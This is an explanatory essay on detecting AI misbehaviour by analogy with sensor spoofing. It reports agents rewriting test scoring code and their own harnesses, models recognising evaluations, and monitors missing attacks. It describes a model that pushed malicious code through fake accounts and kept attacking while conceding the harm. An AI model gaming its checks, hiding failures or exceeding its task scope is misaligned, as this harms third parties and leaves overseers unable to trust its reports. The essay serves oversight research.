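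This failure is possible but has not been demonstrated. The researcher who raised the objection knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms were impossible to tell apart in practice. Even so, he or she gave only about a 20% chance that a precise version of the opposite claim, that such mechanisms can always be told apart, is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the objection is right, defenders will need to rely on some other feature of tampering, such as the difficulty of deceiving well-protected sensors.

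### Exploiting a weak test and hiding a bad outcome

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair a program and checks the result with ten tests. The agent might write code that returns the ten expected answers and does nothing else. This exploits weak tests, but the test results are accurate. If the agent instead rewrote the test script to always report ten passes, that would be measurement tampering.

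Neither action alone proves that the agent was trying to hide a failure. Training may have rewarded passing tests, and the agent may have found an easy way to pass. To show deliberate concealment, investigators would need evidence that the agent recognized the outcome as bad and acted to keep the developer from finding out.

AI models have done both in tests. In November 2025, the US standards institute NIST collected several cases that other organizations had found. The evaluation group METR saw models change tests or scoring code and get access to existing answers. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. On another benchmark, agents assigned to fix bugs found information about later versions of the code in the project's history.

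Changing scoring code is tampering, while looking up an answer exploits a gap in the test. NIST counts both as cheating because either can make a score misleading. Its definition depends on what the evaluator intended, not on what the model intended or understood. That suits an organization that wants accurate scores, but a count of cheating cases based on this definition can include some in which the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

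Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly by creating impossible versions of common benchmarks. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Impossible tasks make cheating easy to identify, but they may encourage it, so the rates don't show how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could solve honestly.

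### Agents that change their own test harness

Some agents can also edit their harness, the software that runs and scores them. A self-improving agent proposes changes to its harness, tests the new version, and keeps the changes that seem to help. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless update in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it.

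This kind of change can last because it affects which versions survive. If an agent's real accuracy is 60% but its harness records 100%, the selection process will choose it over a version with an accurate score of 80%. Later versions may then inherit the false score along with any real improvements.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of five systems. They first tested it on real updates with known tampering added. They paired each tampering edit with a harmless edit that had the same apparent purpose and was in the same part of the code. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A smaller model trained for the task found 83.4% of the tampering edits but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless ones, so its flags were useless for detecting tampering.

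| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is a partial exception because its agents change their working files and shared settings but don't evolve their own harness. In HyperAgents and DGM, some problems from the first ten iterations remained after 80 to 100 iterations.

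The percentages are rough estimates. Luna missed about a quarter of the known tampering, so it may also have missed some in the real runs. False alarms would raise the percentages. If an update contained ten harmless edits and Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each, it would wrongly flag at least one in about 48% of such updates. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so the rate for ordinary edits may be lower. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of the findings by hand, but most of the total depends on Luna's classifications.

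"Tampering" also has a broad meaning in this audit, covering inaccurate records, missing test results, use of forbidden data and failure to follow required procedures. About half of the findings in HyperAgents concerned procedures. By design, the labels do not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the change improved its score, so they include careless programming as well as edits that make a bad result look good.

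The audit is therefore good evidence that self-improving agents can damage the measurements used to select them, and that the damage can persist. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were hiding bad outcomes on purpose. A false accuracy score is a problem for a developer choosing which version to keep, whether or not the agent intended it, but an agent that is trying to conceal a failure also has a reason to avoid the next audit.

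## Which sensor-security lessons carry over to AI systems

An agent that can edit its own harness can change measurements before they reach the people who rely on them, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. The detection methods that held up best on physical sensors used a channel the attacker couldn't change, a secret the attacker couldn't read, or a response the attacker couldn't predict. Whether they work on AI systems depends on whether overseers have any of these advantages.

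| Method | What the defender needs | Closest counterpart for an AI system | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process model | An accurate model and some readings or commands out of the attacker's reach | Comparing an agent's results with what good work should produce | Good work takes many forms |
| Traces of forgery | A feature of real signals that is hard to copy | Looking for oddities in an agent's reports | False text costs no more to write than true text |
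| Different sensors | A channel the attacker can't change | Records kept outside the agent's reach | The agent may have access to several records at once |
| Secret challenge | A secret the attacker can't read, or a response it can't predict | Tests hidden among ordinary tasks | The model may recognize the test |
| Signatures | A key the attacker can't use | Signed logs | A signed statement can still be false |

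Searching for traces of forgery does not carry over well to AI systems. Checking the direction of GPS signals works because an attacker needs several transmitters to imitate several satellites. An AI model writes true and false reports with the same program and sends them through the same channel, so any difference may show only in its internal activity.

A developer can easily sign log entries as they arrive, which makes later changes detectable. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on provable inference, which generally means proving that a particular model produced a particular output. But developers also need to know whether the output is true, and neither method shows that, just as a signature on a video doesn't show that the camera was filming a room rather than a screen.

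### Why a good report can be weak evidence

A good report is strong evidence of success only if a failure would probably have produced a different report. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks fail, and every successful task produces a good report. If only 5% of failed tasks produce one, a good report lowers the chance of failure from 10% to about 0.6%. If the agent makes 90% of its failures look like successes, a good report lowers the chance only to about 9%.

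A network log that the agent can't edit provides another check. If the log looks normal after every successful task and after 20% of failed ones, whatever the agent reports, the chance of failure is about 2% when the report and the log both look good.

Training that rewards good reports can make them less informative, even if the AI isn't malicious. This is the best argument for treating AI oversight as a sensor-security problem. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) concludes that when developers treat an AI system as a potential adversary, they should treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display this material as critical security infrastructure.

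In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered a serious incident through a record outside the agents' own reports. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during tests of AI models' hacking abilities, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Investigators found that Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

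Rein adds that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. But as with a ship's GPS alarm, fast detection is much less useful without a fast response. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for about two and a half hours.

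Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone will search the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling records for METR.

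Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years, so using an AI reviewer was hard to avoid. But if Claude has the same blind spot as a reviewer that it has as an agent, the extra review won't help, just as a second GPS receiver won't help a ship if it picks up the same false signals as the first.

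### Where the comparison breaks down

A GPS spoofer is usually outside the ship and has to get false signals in. An AI agent may run the process it reports on, write the logs and know how people check them. Such an agent is more like a cooperative victim, such as a dishonest crew that spoofs its own ship's GPS, than an outside attacker. Three reports from that agent are no more independent than three antennas that the crew can feed false signals.

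Common oversight arrangements can make this worse. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes human oversight as a possible target of attack, including by compromised AI agents. In the paper's general diagram, the AI system sends operating data to the people overseeing it, who pass the data to software that helps them make decisions. The people and the software therefore get their data from the same source, as the operators and alarms did at Natanz. The diagram also includes reports sent directly by users, which could reveal a problem missing from the system's own data.

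An AI system may also produce the records that people use to judge other AI systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 set of case studies that includes frontier models falsifying labels for AI monitoring. A monitor trained on such labels could learn the errors.

Overseers also have no fixed model like the physical one a plant's defenders use, because no equation determines what a good research report or a well-designed program should look like. They can still run narrow checks, such as whether a program passes a given test, but these leave out much of what makes the work good.

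A detector can instead look for signs of bad behavior, but those signs may not appear. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's follow-up study, recreated the incident in simulation with several models. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that looked only for such reasoning would miss the rest. Flat readings got past a rule-based plant detector for a similar reason.

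### What overseers can do that a spoofer's victim can't

Overseers can copy an AI system and rerun it with one fact changed, which a ship's navigator can't do with a spoofer. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to study what Mythos 5 did when it had more evidence that its target was a real person.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The team took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet's responses. They also asked the model directly, from the same starting point, whether an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

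Once given about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 added facts. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question's wording. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

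Research on latent knowledge aims to get truthful answers from a model. In this study, the model's answers were often truthful, but its behavior didn't match them. A developer might therefore ask a separate copy of the model about each risky action before allowing it. The study didn't test this safeguard, and it could easily have failed in the original incident, because the model usually answered correctly only after the team had added facts.

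Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification the model gave, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding tool and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use such tools keep the same file. The team considers this pattern evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. Asking the model several times and averaging the answers would reduce random errors but not this bias.

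Biased reasoning also weakens monitors that read it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic analyzed a separate incident and concluded that its offline monitor probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

Overseers can also retrain a system after catching it. The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting down a system when its internal processing looks anomalous and training it on the case that raised the alarm. This fails if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can tell what the system should have done. Retraining on flagged cases may also favor behavior that the detector doesn't flag, much as training on an evaluator's judgments can favor answers that the evaluator believes even if they are false.

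### Secret tests that models can recognize

A physical watermark works because water in a heated tank warms up whether or not the heater's setting is a test. An AI model can respond differently if it detects a test, so the tester has to hide which tasks are tests, as well as the answers.

In simulated tests, the tester takes the spoofer's role, supplying false readings that the model can check for consistency. In the UK AISI study, models considered whether websites were real and examined the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An agent on a long task may inspect many files, services and network responses, and the simulation has to keep them all consistent. A GPS spoofer faces the same difficulty when a vehicle has several kinds of sensors.

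Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates for two later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were 0.3% and 0%.

Two kinds of recognition complicate these results, and they can bias them in opposite directions:

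- A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the test may overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the team left it out of the experiments with edited summaries for this reason.
- A model that suspects a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended, may behave better than usual, so the test may understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often.

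A model's written reasoning may not reveal how well it can recognize a test. When the team later asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted the idea, so the 45% isn't a direct measure of what the model recognized during the task either.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. A simple calculation shows how much recognition the second explanation would need. If a model attacks at rate *q* when it doesn't recognize a test and never attacks when it does, and it recognizes a share *r* of tests, then

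observed attack rate = (1 − *r*) × *q*

A model would have to recognize 99.5% of the tests to reduce a 60% attack rate to 0.3% through recognition alone. If better training had already reduced *q*, the attack rate on tests the model doesn't recognize, to 3%, recognizing 90% would be enough. The low rates could therefore reflect both real improvement and recognition, and the attack rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

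A low rate may also mean that a model couldn't carry out an attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mainly cited practical barriers. Its 0% is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Opus 5.5's 0%, because Opus 5.5 mainly cited the attack being harmful or out of scope.

Other models have recognized tests too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral evaluation. This happened more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where testers most need reliable results. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs that the model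 knew about evaluations and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning.

Keeping the test environment secret is also difficult. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran in an isolated environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

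The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Work by the Alignment Research Center supports part of this argument, since the center expects it to be far easier to recognize an input that triggers a hidden behavior when it arrives than to find the behavior by examining the model beforehand. Live monitoring also needs no fake environment, but it lets the first harmful action happen in the real world unless something else blocks it.

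Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated creates another risk, because the statement may be false. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says nothing around it is real.

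### Internal activity as another sensor

Researchers can sometimes use a model's internal activity to detect and reduce its recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

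The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so the 8% may be too low. It may also have disturbed other parts of the model's behavior, which could make the figure too high or too low. But the subtraction exposed a failure that the ordinary test had missed completely, and it relied on access that a spoofer's victim never has.

Monitoring a model's internal activity is becoming more important because written reasoning may reveal less in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only text would then miss more of the model's reasoning.

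Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools can still add information when their output disagrees with the model's written reasoning, for example if the internal activity indicates that the model has recognized a test and the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

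This extra sensor isn't fully independent, because the model that writes the report also produces the internal activity. In backdoor experiments, models have learned to disguise that activity from detectors that read it directly. The sensor is also hard to calibrate. Engineers can check a water gauge with a ruler, but researchers often don't know what a model's internal activity should show. They therefore test their tools on models with planted problems, which may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

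### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Outside reviewers have examined how well Anthropic's safeguards work together. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also relied on alignment tests and monitoring, and acknowledged that models might recognize evaluations more often than it believed.

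*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

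Safety that depends on a model's limited ability can disappear with the next model. Silencing an active sensor at random to detect spoofing has a similar weakness, because it can fail against attackers with faster equipment. Mythos 5.2 is better at solving problems without written reasoning, which suggests that at least one of these limits on models is already changing.

The review also had limited access to evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. There is no sign that Anthropic misled the reviewers, but people who work from a company's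 own account can't easily find a problem the company has missed.

METR had better terms for a November review of a different risk, the automation of AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

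### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

The value of the sensor comparison depends heavily on how many important outcomes leave records that an AI system can't change. Sending data out of a network usually leaves such a record, but a subtly wrong research result may not if nobody else has measured the answer. Researchers could test this by giving a team control of everything an agent can change, telling it which records the defenders keep, and asking it to conceal known failures in an isolated environment. They would then count how many failures can still be detected from the remaining records.

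Researchers can also test whether newer models have improved or merely recognize tests. They could suppress the internal signs of recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and check whether attacks remain rare. They would also need to suppress an unrelated internal pattern of similar strength, to measure how much the intervention itself changes behavior. A low attack rate in both conditions would support the explanation that training improved the models, provided the suppression prevented recognition.

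Records of ordinary use would provide a second check. To be 95% confident that a model attacks in fewer than one in 10,000 comparable tasks, reviewers would need about 30,000 such tasks without an attack. They would also need a way to detect every attack, so this check depends on the outside records too.

The main question for internal monitors is whether they still work on models that have had a chance to adapt. Developers should test these monitors the same way as sensor detectors, with outside attackers and a separate count of false alarms. They should repeat the test for each new model, because a monitor calibrated on one model may be inaccurate on the next.

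METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic needs the same repeated testing. If a new model can do much more without written reasoning or better conceal its work, the July assessment won't apply to it, even if Anthropic's safeguards haven't changed.
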